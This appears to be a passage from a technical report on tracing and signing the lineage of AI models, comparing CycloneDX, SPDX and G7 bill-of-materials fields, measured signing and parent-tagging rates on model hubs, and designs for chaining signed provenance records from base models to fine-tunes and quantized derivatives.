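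| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's exact hash | Optional, in the ancestor's entry | Optional, in the parent's element |
| Kind of change | Free text, or a workflow under formulation | Free text, or a run under the Build profile |
| Training data | In the model card or as a separate component | A dataset element and a "trainedOn" relationship |
| Adapter | A component with the base model as ancestor | An element with the base model as ancestor |
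| Merge of two parents | Two entries under ancestors | Two "ancestorOf" relationships |

Both formats are weak at recording what kind of change was made to a model. OWASP CycloneDX lists fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning (removing weights that matter little) and adapters as changes that are important to capture in the pedigree, but the pedigree has no field for choosing one from a fixed list. In the Llama example, the only sign that the change was a fine-tune is a phrase in the description of the parent. SPDX 3.0 has a field for the energy that fine-tuning consumed, but none that marks the link between two models as a fine-tune. B's note is easy for a person to read, but a program searching ten thousand bills for quantized descendants of Larch would have to interpret free text written by thousands of people.

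If B had published only an adapter for Larch, Larch would be the adapter's ancestor, since B trained the adapter to work with Larch's weights, and also a dependency, since nobody can run the adapter without loading Larch. Both formats can record dependencies separately from ancestry, and a good bill would include both. Recording only the ancestry leaves out the fact that users need A's files, while recording only the dependency makes the adapter look like any program that calls Larch.

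A bill of materials can be ambiguous about a merge because "ancestor" can mean parent or grandparent. If a bill lists Larch and Larch-Contracts as the two ancestors of a third model, somebody may have merged them, or may have fine-tuned Larch-Contracts and listed the whole line back to Larch. In CycloneDX, an author can avoid the ambiguity by putting Larch inside the pedigree of Larch-Contracts when it is a grandparent. In SPDX, an author can add an "ancestorOf" relationship between Larch and Larch-Contracts to show that one came from the other, but the third model could still be a merge of the two. Neither format has a dedicated place for the proportions of a merge, such as 60% of one model and 40% of the other, so an author would have to put them in a note, in the workflow or, in SPDX, among the model's general settings.

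The available tools will probably matter more to most publishers than these differences. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator for SPDX bills and describes practical tools for the AI profile as scarce. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which covers another generator, adds that having two partly incompatible standards confuses developers, and that few use either for AI.

### How the SPDX fields came about

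Lineage would probably have a larger place among SPDX's mandatory fields if its designers had aimed for completeness. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who took part in the work, describe why they didn't. A working group formed in 2021 and met online every week, with meetings open to anyone. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom had come more than six times. It considered 103 candidate fields, many of them from model cards and similar documents, and required only those that real projects were most likely to have already. The result was 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets. (The paper gives the total as 36.)

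Public consultation began in May 2023 and brought in 20 proposed changes, of which the group accepted 16. Earlier comments had also changed the design. At a conference in Japan in 2022, people objected that tracking the lineage of models and of data separately would make the format harder to adopt, so the group combined the two in one field on how the data was collected. That may have helped adoption, but people wouldn't expect to find a parent model in that field. The group also replaced free text with structured values in the fields for energy use and test scores, after someone at a 2023 conference asked whether software could search them.

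The paper then tests the specification in four ways.

The first was a comparison with laws and standards. SPDX had a place for 13 of the 14 kinds of information that two articles of the EU AI Act require, everything in the American and European rules for medical devices that the team examined, and more than 90% of the material in eight IEEE standards on ethical design. It had no explicit way to record who took part in testing. The perfect result for medical devices is partly due to free-text fields such as "comment", as the team acknowledges, and these fields can hold almost any information.

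For the second test, the team started from six uses for AI bills of materials described by a group that the US cybersecurity agency CISA convened. It drew 46 requirements from eight published studies and was able to map all of them. Reviewers in two working groups were broadly positive about the mapping but said they would need more time to check it line by line.

The third test was a set of interviews with ten practitioners from outside the working group, held before the official release. The interviewers didn't show them the proposed fields, so their answers are better evidence of what users want than reactions to a finished list would have been. SPDX covered everything the interviewees asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group has proposed for version 3.1. One executive called the traceability of algorithms and training sets "a general mystery across the industry".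 The paper's table of the interviewees' requests lists lineage under data but not under models. The interviews ended in mid-2023, and perhaps people would mention base models more often now.

The last test took place at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. SPDX fields covered everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists, and could supply 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For third-party models, the team automatically filled in 40% of the bill's fields from web pages and services such as Hugging Face's. The 40% figure matters most for someone like volunteer C, who has to describe another company's model from public information.

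All four tests examine whether the format can record the information and how easily someone can fill it in. None compares a completed bill with how the model was made.

### The G7 minimum elements

CycloneDX and SPDX leave most fields optional, so two valid bills for the same model may have little in common. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of experts from the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", in collaboration with the European Commission. The list is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a format. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

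| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself, including its author, signature, tool and date |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, its components and its data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, hash, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence |
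| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The models cluster should identify a model by its name, version, date and at least one identifier that software can process, such as a purl or a commit hash. The author should include all the identifiers that exist. The file's hash has one element for its value and another for the algorithm. An author without access to the file should mark the hash as unknown.

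The hash may be that of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". Larch consists of three files with three hashes, so two careful authors could record different ones and appear to be describing different models. The extra digest that OMS can compute for a whole release would be a natural choice, but the G7 document doesn't specify which hash to record.

A model's origin gets less attention than its identity, and there is no separate element for a parent model. Lineage, such as which earlier model was fine-tuned, belongs in the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations. The producer element can name several companies, including those that did the pre-training and the fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which company did what. Datasets, by contrast, have a separate provenance element, which covers who contributed the data, how they collected it and how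 it was then processed.

One element in the metadata cluster fills part of this gap by recording dependencies between components, including cases in which one component is "largely derived" from another. If host D listed C's 4-bit file, Larch-Contracts and Larch as three models in its bill, each with a hash, it could use this element to connect them. The bill would then be a good record of the whole line, provided that D knew it.

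### Whose word is it?

Ecma International states that its standard includes no mechanism for verifying whether a bill is accurate or complete. Software can check a bill's form, such as whether it is valid JSON with the expected fields, but this catches few errors in the content. Two examples in OWASP's guide contain errors that such a check would miss because the values have the right form. One lists the training approach of Qwen-7B as "supervised", although the guide's glossary describes large language models as the product of self-supervised training. The other gives the version of a single NVIDIA library as 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in its identifier.

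Generating a bill automatically doesn't correct errors in the model card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP generator that takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects the information in its repository and model card, and formats it as a CycloneDX bill. If B's model card names the wrong parent, the generated bill will too. The bill may also look more reliable than the card, because a tool produced it in a standard format.

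Whoever runs such a tool is the bill's author, and may have had nothing to do with the model. The G7 document therefore lists the bill's author separately from the model's producer, and calls for the author's signature. As with any signed claim, the signature proves who made the claim, not that it is true. A stranger who generates and signs a bill for Larch-Contracts knows no more about B's training run than any other reader of the model card.

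B does know which model it started from, but may not tell the truth. Suppose B started from a rival's model whose licence forbids commercial use, and wrote "Larch" in the pedigree instead. A customer could check B's signature on the bill, hash the files of Larch-Contracts, and compare the parent's hash with A's signed manifest. All three checks would succeed. They confirm that B wrote the bill, that it describes the files on the customer's disk, and that a file called Larch with that hash exists, but not that B's model was built from Larch. B can just as easily mark the list of training data as complete without mentioning that a rival's chatbot drafted some of it.

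SPDX records the supplier's declared licence and the conclusion of the bill's author in separate relationships, so a reader can see when they differ. Its "ancestorOf" relationship has no such division, so a parent copied from a model card looks the same as one an auditor confirmed. CycloneDX 1.7 can record who supplied each piece of information in its citations object, and evidence and counter-evidence in its declarations object, but an author can fill in a pedigree without using either. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared a framework for documenting AI security, field by field, with SPDX 3.0 and the earlier CycloneDX 1.6. It concluded that neither explicitly calls for evidence such as the output of tests on a running model.

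B's signature is still useful because B can't later disown the claim, and the parent's hash makes the claim specific enough for someone to disprove. Lab A could add some support by listing Larch-Contracts among Larch's descendants, which CycloneDX allows. But unless A had seen the training run or tested the resulting model, it would only be repeating what B had told it.

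## How many models are signed, and how accurate are their lineage records?

The share of models that are signed, the share of signatures that users verify and the share of models that declare their ancestry correctly are separate rates, and a high signing rate doesn't imply that the other two are high. Researchers have counted signatures on Hugging Face, but of an older kind than OMS. They have also counted how many uploaders name a parent model, which is much easier than finding out how many name the right one. The evidence on verification comes from surveys and interviews.

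### NVIDIA's catalogue

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own hub, the NGC Catalog, since March 2025. It signs each model with OMS just before publication, so one signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and related files. OMS signatures can't yet include claims about where a model came from, so a valid signature on an NGC model doesn't verify the model's lineage.

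NVIDIA signs models under its own identity even when another company trained them. The screenshot of a signed model in NVIDIA's announcement shows Meta's Llama 3.1, and the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is also a Llama model. A successful check confirms that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta released the same files. The version in the example has the tag "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that somebody changed at least a small part of the package. Similarly, Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 in its demonstration, but Red Hat's signature can't show that IBM released those files.

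Users of NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, have to check model signatures themselves. They first look up the 64-character identifier of the model variant that NIM has selected, then search a file inside the software container to find the matching version in NGC. They then download that version, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the OMS tool on them. NIM automatically compares only the checksums of downloaded files, which catches damaged downloads.

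This procedure has two weak points. First, the certificate, model and signature all come from NGC's own servers, so an intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three. A customer can avoid this by using a certificate obtained earlier or by another route. Second, the instructions have the user verify a fresh copy in a separate folder, and the files that NIM is already running may be elsewhere on the machine. For the Llama 3.1 package in the screenshot, that means downloading another 131 GB. The result applies to the running model only if the two copies are identical, and the user relies on NIM's checksums to confirm that.

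Many users will probably just look for the "Signed" badge on the model's page. The badge shows that a signature exists, but not that the user's copy matches it. Neither of NVIDIA's guides gives the number of customers who run the full check.

### Who signs on Kaggle?

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's hub, that spares model authors nearly all the work of signing. It mentions Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but the system it describes is a prototype, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle routinely signs models.

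In the prototype, authors upload a model as before. Because they are logged in to Kaggle, Kaggle can act as the login provider and confirm their account identity to Sigstore. It then signs the model through Sigstore under that identity and stores the signature next to the model.

The certificate thus names the uploader, but Kaggle vouches for that name and makes the signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) distinguishes between registries where the author signs and registries that sign on the author's behalf. Signing by the registry is easier for authors, but users can't detect changes that the registry makes before signing. Kaggle's prototype has the same drawback, although the signature carries the uploader's name.

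Suppose company B uploads Larch-Contracts to such a hub and an intruder there alters the weights before the hub signs them. The signature will be valid and in B's name. B can discover the change by comparing the signed manifest with the hashes of its own copy, but a customer who has only the hub's copy can't. Someone who stole B's access token wouldn't need to break into the hub, because it would automatically sign their upload in B's name. B could notice the unexpected entry in Sigstore's log if it was watching.

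OpenSSF says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but this is true only if the hub has correctly identified Meta's accounts. The prototype uses access controls to decide who may sign for an organisation, so these controls now matter as much as the cryptography. Kaggle also checks each signature itself and displays the result. Users can check signatures themselves with the OMS command-line tool or a notebook, but the hub hosts the notebook, so only the command-line check is independent of the hub.

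### Signatures on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository managed by Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Anyone who makes a commit can sign it with their own key. In an early attempt to count these signatures, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had a repository with signed commits.

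Schorlemmer and colleagues examined a larger set of models, with data up to the end of 2023. They started from 559,517 models, removed those that required users to accept terms first, and kept the 128,338 with at least five commits. They found that 20.2% of the existing signatures were good, which is different from the share of models that were signed.

Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys at the time, so the researchers couldn't verify the signatures directly. They counted a signature as good if the website marked it as verified and bad otherwise. Some of the "bad" signatures may have been valid ones for which Hugging Face had no key. Ordinary users couldn't verify signatures directly either and had to trust the website's label. A commit signature also covers only one person's change, and a repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits.

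The figures were higher for two ordinary software registries, at 68.5% for Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, and 50.2% for PyPI, which distributes Python packages. Docker Hub, which distributes container images, scored 100%. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that dedicated tools improve signature quality, since Docker Hub was the only one of the four registries to have them. But its perfect score is partly a result of how they measured it. Docker's tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature, so the researchers could only record whether a signature was present, and they treated every one they found as valid.

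The finding about how many packages are signed is more useful for model hubs. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005 and nearly all its packages have them, while signing on PyPI declined after PyPI began to play it down in 2018. Famous attacks and new security standards had no measurable effect on signing rates. Publishers who had signed once tended to continue. The comparison assumes that publishers on the four registries are otherwise similar, which is doubtful when some publish Java libraries and others publish neural networks. Still, the size of Maven's effect suggests that a hub's rules will matter more than warnings about malicious models.

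A hub can also raise the signing rate by signing automatically, even if no more authors choose to sign. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits to code repositories and found correct signatures on 33%. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Excluding these and bot commits left 399,520 commits, of which only 9.65% were correctly signed. In the machine-learning repositories, 82 of 1,723 contributors had correctly signed at least one commit. If hubs start signing models at upload, counts of signed models will need the same correction.

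The Hugging Face counts predate OMS, so they are a baseline and can't show how many publishers have adopted the new format. A count of signed commits would also miss OMS signatures, which publishers can upload like any other file, even if the hub doesn't support them. Hubs can also check these signatures and show users the result.

### Do users verify anything?

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who use them in GitHub projects. To verify a base model, respondents rely on its metadata and reputation and seldom inspect it technically. This suggests that the verification rate is low, but doesn't give a figure.

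Bills of materials are more familiar in ordinary software, but recipients rarely check them there either. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. Their companies required bills of materials from vendors, mostly to comply with government rules, but had no clear way to use them. They had to trust that each bill was correct, because the only way to verify one was to take the product apart by hand. One participant did this occasionally, but nobody claimed to do it sustainably. Another said that in-toto attestations weren't reaching customers yet.

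For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies about Sigstore. Thirteen of the 17 said their organisation used it, but this is weak evidence of how common Sigstore is, because the researchers recruited partly through people who help to run in-toto. The interviews, which concerned ordinary software rather than AI models, are more informative about what annoys people who already want to sign.

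Eight interviewees praised how easy Sigstore is to use, and one pointed out that signing and verifying take one command each. The public transparency log was both an attraction and a problem. Five said it didn't suit private setups, mainly because it could expose sensitive information about a company's products, and three had trouble using it on machines cut off from the internet. One supported the log but wanted to be "careful who it's transparent to". Four had run into the public service's rate limits on signatures. Six found the documentation inadequate, and some wanted support for more of their build systems.

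A company can avoid the public log by running its own copy of Sigstore, but only two interviewees had managed to set one up. Others mentioned poor documentation or infrastructure costs. Of the eight who used Sigstore's log, three were still running pilots, and one interviewee objected to the effort of monitoring the log.

Some of these obstacles may be worse for models. If lab A followed CoSAI's advice to sign soon after training and used the public service, the log would show that somebody at A had signed something, perhaps months before A wanted to announce Larch. The limits on volume look less serious. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months, or about 3.5 million a month, according to Kalu and colleagues. Hugging Face gained 1,145,805 models in 2025, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan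 and Rahman, 2026). Signing each of them once would have added less than 3% to Sigstore's early load, though a hub sending all its requests from one place could still hit a per-customer limit.

### How many models name a parent?

On Hugging Face, uploaders record a model's ancestry in the base-model field of the structured data at the top of the model card. The hub turns the entry into tags. The tag for a fine-tune contains the parent's account and name, so the tag for Larch-Contracts would point to Larch in A's account. Unlike the hash in a careful bill of materials, the tag doesn't identify a particular version of Larch.

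*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) and a training-dataset tag on only 7.1%. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models specify their parent.

The 70% of models without a parent tag include models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, and derivatives whose uploaders left the field empty. The counts don't separate the two groups, so calculating the share with a missing parent would require finding out which untagged models are derivatives. Laufer and colleagues, who built their family trees from the tags, acknowledge that many models may be related without a recorded link.

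Horwitz and colleagues propose to fill the gaps in lineage records with a "Model Atlas", a graph that connects every model to the models it came from. Their first version covers about 63,000 documented models. They want software to infer the missing links from the models' weights, and argue that stricter documentation rules wouldn't help with the millions of models already online.

They put the share of Hugging Face models without a model card at over 60% in one passage and over 50% in another. Laufer and colleagues downloaded the cards and found that 33% of 1.86 million models had none. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) gives a similar figure, over 31%, for March 2025. The lower figures are more credible because they agree with each other and at least one comes from a direct count.

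A card may name the parent in its text even if the structured field is empty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often this happens on 2,055 derivatives from an ancestry-tracing benchmark, nearly all of them fine-tunes. The benchmark's version of the cards omits the structured block. A simple program extracted model names from the remaining text and ranked them by order of appearance. The recorded parent was among them in 54.3% of cases, almost always in first place. In the same audit, a method that learns from the graph of known relationships ranked the right parent first in only 44.2% of cases.

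The other 46% of cards may still have been correct, because in most of them the text probably didn't name the parent in a form the program could recognise. A match doesn't prove that the parent is right, because the uploader usually wrote both the text and the structured field and could have put the same mistake or lie in both.

When a model is linked to its parent, the link may not record what kind of change was made. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives the example of a chain of three models in which the second link lacks the label "quantization". A reader can see which model descends from which, but not that the last step only compressed the model. The paper describes a classifier trained to predict such labels from a model's other metadata. It reports that the classifier improved accuracy on the kind of change by 31.4%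 over simpler methods, which copy the most common value among related models. Predicted labels are useful for searching a hub but are poor evidence in a dispute, because the classifier relies on other metadata and assumes the parent link is correct.

People who try to trace a model's lineage often fail. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users said they had managed to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse. Among publishers, 36% complained that derivatives weren't clearly linked to their parents, 34% that there was no standard format for lineage, and 26% that inconsistent names made models hard to follow. Those who succeeded mostly used documentation and metadata, so they learned what the uploaders had declared.

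Other information also gets lost or changed between parent and child. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that 15% differed. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires publishers to pass the terms on. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence. A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated.

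None of these figures measures how often declared parents are wrong. The tag counts show only how often uploaders fill in the field, so a model would count as documented even if its uploader wrote "Larch" when the parent was really a rival's model. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the weights of a sample of derivatives with those of their declared parents, using methods that later sections describe.

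### What AIBOM generators can fill in

SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) said that adoption of AI bills of materials was slow and that many existing bills were incomplete or inaccurate, but it gave no figures. Erfan and colleagues give figures, but only for bills they generated themselves. They ran OWASP's generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models, out of nearly 3 million, that had more than 100 downloads. Their results therefore show what a tool can extract from the hub, but not how many publishers provide their own bills.

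The average bill scored 54.3 out of 100 on the generator's own scale, and the scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7. The scale is generous at the bottom. Twenty points come from four fields, such as the name of the format and a serial number, that the generator can fill in without any help from the model's publisher. The individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Share of bills that include it |
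|---|---|
| Name, type, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A program that checks only whether the field is empty would have passed nearly all of them.

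The zero for intended use is probably due more to the tool than to the publishers. It is hard to believe that none of 97,940 popular models has a card stating its intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Publishers clearly make a difference too. Where a model's page linked a paper and declared a dataset, 49% of the bills included technical limitations, compared with 7% where it did neither. ALOHA, an earlier generator tested on 312 models, also ran into incomplete metadata and model cards that were not standardised.

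The scoring's biggest omission for lineage is the parent model, which isn't among the fields that Erfan and colleagues tabulate, even though they collected the hub's base-model tags. Many of the 269 bills with the top score of 68.7 are for quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A bill for volunteer C's 4-bit file could apparently score just as high without mentioning B or Larch.

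## How can signed records be linked from a base model to its derivatives?

A's signature on Larch and B's signature on Larch-Contracts don't connect the two models. To connect them, somebody has to sign a statement that contains the hashes of both. CoSAI calls this signature chaining. In the Larch example it could work like this:

1. Company B verifies A's signature on its copy of Larch.
2. B fine-tunes Larch, hashes the result and signs an attestation. It contains Larch's hash as the parent, a description of the fine-tuning, and the hash of Larch-Contracts as the output.
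3. Volunteer C verifies B's signature, quantizes Larch-Contracts and signs a similar attestation, with B's output as the parent.

With A's own signed release, that makes three records:

| Signer | Parent | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | None | Training from scratch | 9c07…ae61 |
| Company B | 9c07…ae61 | Fine-tuning on commercial contracts | b27e…91d0 |
| Volunteer C | b27e…91d0 | Quantization to 4 bits | 60fd…2c95 |

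Each parent hash matches the output hash in the row above. These hashes cover only the weights, as in B's bill of materials. A digest of each whole release would be safer because it would also cover the tokenizer and configuration.

A customer who has C's file needs to hash only that file. The other hashes are short strings in signed records, so the customer can check the chain without downloading Larch or Larch-Contracts. Most of the work is hashing the one file, which can be quick on a suitable machine. In 2024, Sigstore's model-transparency project reported that an early version of its tool verified Falcon-7B in 1.8 seconds. Falcon-7B is 14 GB, the same size as Larch.

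B's record could also identify the parent model by the hash of A's signed record instead of the hash of A's files. This fixes exactly which statements B's record relies on, including any about A's data or tests. Linking by file hash is more flexible, because people can attach new records to the same model later. But it allows loops, because one false attestation can describe model X as made from Y while another describes Y as made from X. Record hashes rule this out, since the earlier record would have to contain the hash of one that didn't exist yet.

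### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity in model signing:

| Level | CoSAI's name for it | In the Larch example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic artifact integrity | A signs Larch's files |
| 2 | Signature chaining and lineage | B signs a statement linking Larch-Contracts to Larch |
| 3 | Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | B also signs details of its data, process and tests, which C's software checks against C's rules |

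NVIDIA's signed catalogue is at level 1. CoSAI doesn't prescribe a format for the link at level 2, so two publishers could both reach that level with records in incompatible formats.

Publishers in one line of descent will often be at different levels. If B signs its files but not their ancestry, C can still record truthfully which file it quantized, but the signed records can't be followed past B to Larch. CoSAI recommends that software fall back to partial verification when this happens. It also suggests that a consumer who makes a new model should pass on the information it has validated. C could state that it had checked A's and B's records, but its users would have to trust C about both.

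### Walking back to a trusted root

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework for recording how software was built. SLSA's *Build*, a guide to checking those records, contains most of the steps that a verifier of models would need. The verifier first sets a policy, which lists the root signers it trusts and the signers it accepts for each kind of change. Adapted to models, the procedure is:

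1. Hash the model and call the result the current hash.
2. If a valid signature from a trusted root signer covers the current hash, this line is complete.
3. Otherwise, look for an attestation that has the current hash as its output. If there is none, report a missing link and stop.
4. Check the attestation's signature. If it fails, report an invalid link and stop.
5. Compare the signer and the process with the policy. If the policy doesn't allow them, report an untrusted link and stop.
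6. Make the parent's hash the current hash and return to step 2. If there are several parents, do this for each. If the hash has already come up on this line, report a loop and stop.

With A as the trusted root, C's file passes after the verifier checks two attestations. If B had not published its attestation, the verifier would report that C's link was valid but that b27e…91d0 had no record, so the customer would know to ask B.

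Anyone can publish an attestation about B's file, including a worthless one, so a practical verifier would try every attestation it found and report failure only if none led to a root.

Step 5 requires the most judgement. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that a SLSA record separates external parameters from internal parameters, which the builder chooses, and from resolved dependencies, which are the artifacts the build needed. For B's fine-tuning, the training settings that B requested would be external parameters, and Larch would be a dependency. A verifier has to compare the external parameters with the expected values, not accept them just because the record is signed. SLSA recommends rejecting any external parameter that the verifier doesn't recognise.

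A verifier can take its expectations from the publisher or from the first version of a model that it accepted. SLSA calls the second approach trust on first use. For example, a customer who had accepted Larch-Contracts 1.0 with Larch as its parent would get a warning if version 2.0 named a different base model. This check would not catch the error if version 1.0 had already named the wrong base model.

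The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. SLSA notes that some distant ancestors will always lack records, such as the compiler's compiler's compiler. A policy for models might require tracing parent models and training data all the way back, but training software only one step. To save repeated work, a verifier can sign a summary of its result for others to use, though they must then trust the verifier as well.

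When a link is missing, a company can use the gate proposed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), which allows, quarantines or blocks a model before anyone at the company can train or deploy it. The gate reads in-toto attestations about training and a CycloneDX bill of materials for the release. In the paper's worked example, a model arrives from a hub with no signing identity and in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines it and lists what the publisher has to supply. If the company then loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees it start suspicious processes, the gate can block it.

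Quarantine is a sensible response to a missing link, since most publishers sign nothing and may have done nothing wrong. But someone has to review the quarantined models, which could include nearly all models at today's signing rates. Tan and colleagues plan to measure this workload, along with delays and false alarms, but their position paper reports no test results.

### Adapters, merges and unpublished parents

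If B had published only an adapter, the adapter's attestation would list Larch's hash as the parent and the adapter's hash as the output. Host D would then load two files, each with its own record. The verifier would also need to check that D's copy of Larch has the hash listed in the adapter's attestation. Otherwise D could load the adapter with a later version of Larch, and each file would pass verification on its own even though B had never tried them together. If D permanently combines the adapter with the base weights, the result is a new file, which needs an attestation with two parents.

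A merged model has two or more parents, and it passes verification only if every line of descent reaches a trusted root. Suppose somebody merges Larch-Contracts with another fine-tune of Larch, trained on medical notes. Both lines lead back to Larch, so the verifier has to check A's signature only once. If the medical model has no attestation, the verifier should report which line failed, because the customer may want to know that the contracts line has a complete record.

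The parent of a published model may be private. Suppose B first fine-tuned Larch on legal textbooks, kept the result private, and then trained that model on contracts to make Larch-Contracts. B can sign an attestation for each step without releasing the intermediate model, because the procedure uses only its hash. An outsider can trace Larch-Contracts back to Larch but can't test the intermediate model or repeat either step.

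B could instead describe both steps in a single attestation that names Larch as the parent. That is simpler, and the link to Larch is still correct. But if somebody later finds a problem with the textbook model, no record will connect that model's hash to Larch-Contracts.

### Designs that go further

Existing designs differ mainly in who signs the link between a base model and its derivative. In the simplest design, the derivative's developer signs it and can claim anything about the derivative's origin.

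In SLSA's stricter levels, the platform that runs the build produces the provenance record. The model-transparency project applied this to machine learning by training a model on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and generating provenance through GitHub's or Google Cloud's build service. The demonstration apparently trained its model from scratch, so it had no parent model to record. The in-toto framework can add a policy for the whole sequence of steps, for example that A must train the model, B must fine-tune it and C must quantize it, in that order.

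*AIBoMGen* goes further by restricting what the user can do. B would upload Larch, the contracts and its settings to an independent training platform, which runs a fixed procedure, hashes everything, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill. B can't run its own code there, because that code could falsify the record. This limits flexibility, and the prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow. The record can include the base model's hash, but *AIBoMGen* leaves linking several bills into a full lineage to future work.

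*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) does link the records. Its software runs each step in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and provides evidence of what ran. The software hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the record with a key generated in that hardware. Each new record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace the history back as far as its policy requires. The software also checks every input before using it, so B would discover a broken link in Larch's history before fine-tuning.

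Atlas stores its records in an extended version of Rekor, using a format that first became popular for tracking photographs and news images. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. They describe the performance figures as preliminary, and support for attesting computation on graphics processors was still limited, so the measured overhead may not apply to large models.

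In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) sign each component separately: datasets, training code, configuration, weights and the software that runs the model. Each dataset gets its own signed hash and version, so a user can find every system trained on it. Their description of a trained system has fields for data and code but no separate field for a parent model, although larger structures could presumably include one. Signing a very large dataset in full takes a lot of computation, so they suggest signing only a sample. This would weaken the protection, because an attacker who knew which blocks were sampled could alter the others.

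Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four uses and find it better on each. The comparison is unfair to SPDX, which they describe as treating datasets as generic files, with no way to relate code to the resulting model. SPDX 3.0 can describe datasets and training runs in some detail, so TAIBOM's real advantage is that it requires signatures.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, have tested their design the most, but none of their tests followed a base model through fine-tuning to a derivative. They extend CycloneDX for secure research environments, where scientists analyse confidential data. Their software monitors an analysis, records the hashes of the model, software container and results, and produces a signed bill of materials. In one test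 it rebuilt software environments at four sites with 98.7% fidelity. The signed history covers code sources, containers and the process that ran the analysis.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the longest chain. It is a draft that Sharif submitted individually to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The chain runs from the training data through the weights, an optional quantization and the deployment to each answer the model gives. Each stage's signed record contains the hash of the previous record. A customer of D would receive a signature with each answer and could trace it back to the data.

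C's step fits Sharif's scheme well. The quantization record contains the hashes of the original and compressed weights, the method, the hash of the program C used, and the rounding error in each layer. B's step doesn't fit, because the record for a set of weights refers to training data and has no field for a parent model. The listed steps for verifying a full chain also go from the deployment directly to the weights and the data, without checking the quantization record. These gaps would be easy to fix, but the draft was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed.

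| Design | Signer | Tested on | Measured cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto and SLSA | The build platform, at SLSA's stricter levels | Training on CIFAR10 | None reported for models | In use for software; early use for fine-tuning |
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | TensorFlow jobs lasting 13 to 231 seconds | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job | Proof of concept |
| Atlas | Software using a key from a TEE | Two fine-tuning pipelines | Under 8% of training time | Prototype |
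| TAIBOM | Signing authorities that the user trusts | Comparison on four uses | None reported | Proposal with a toolkit |
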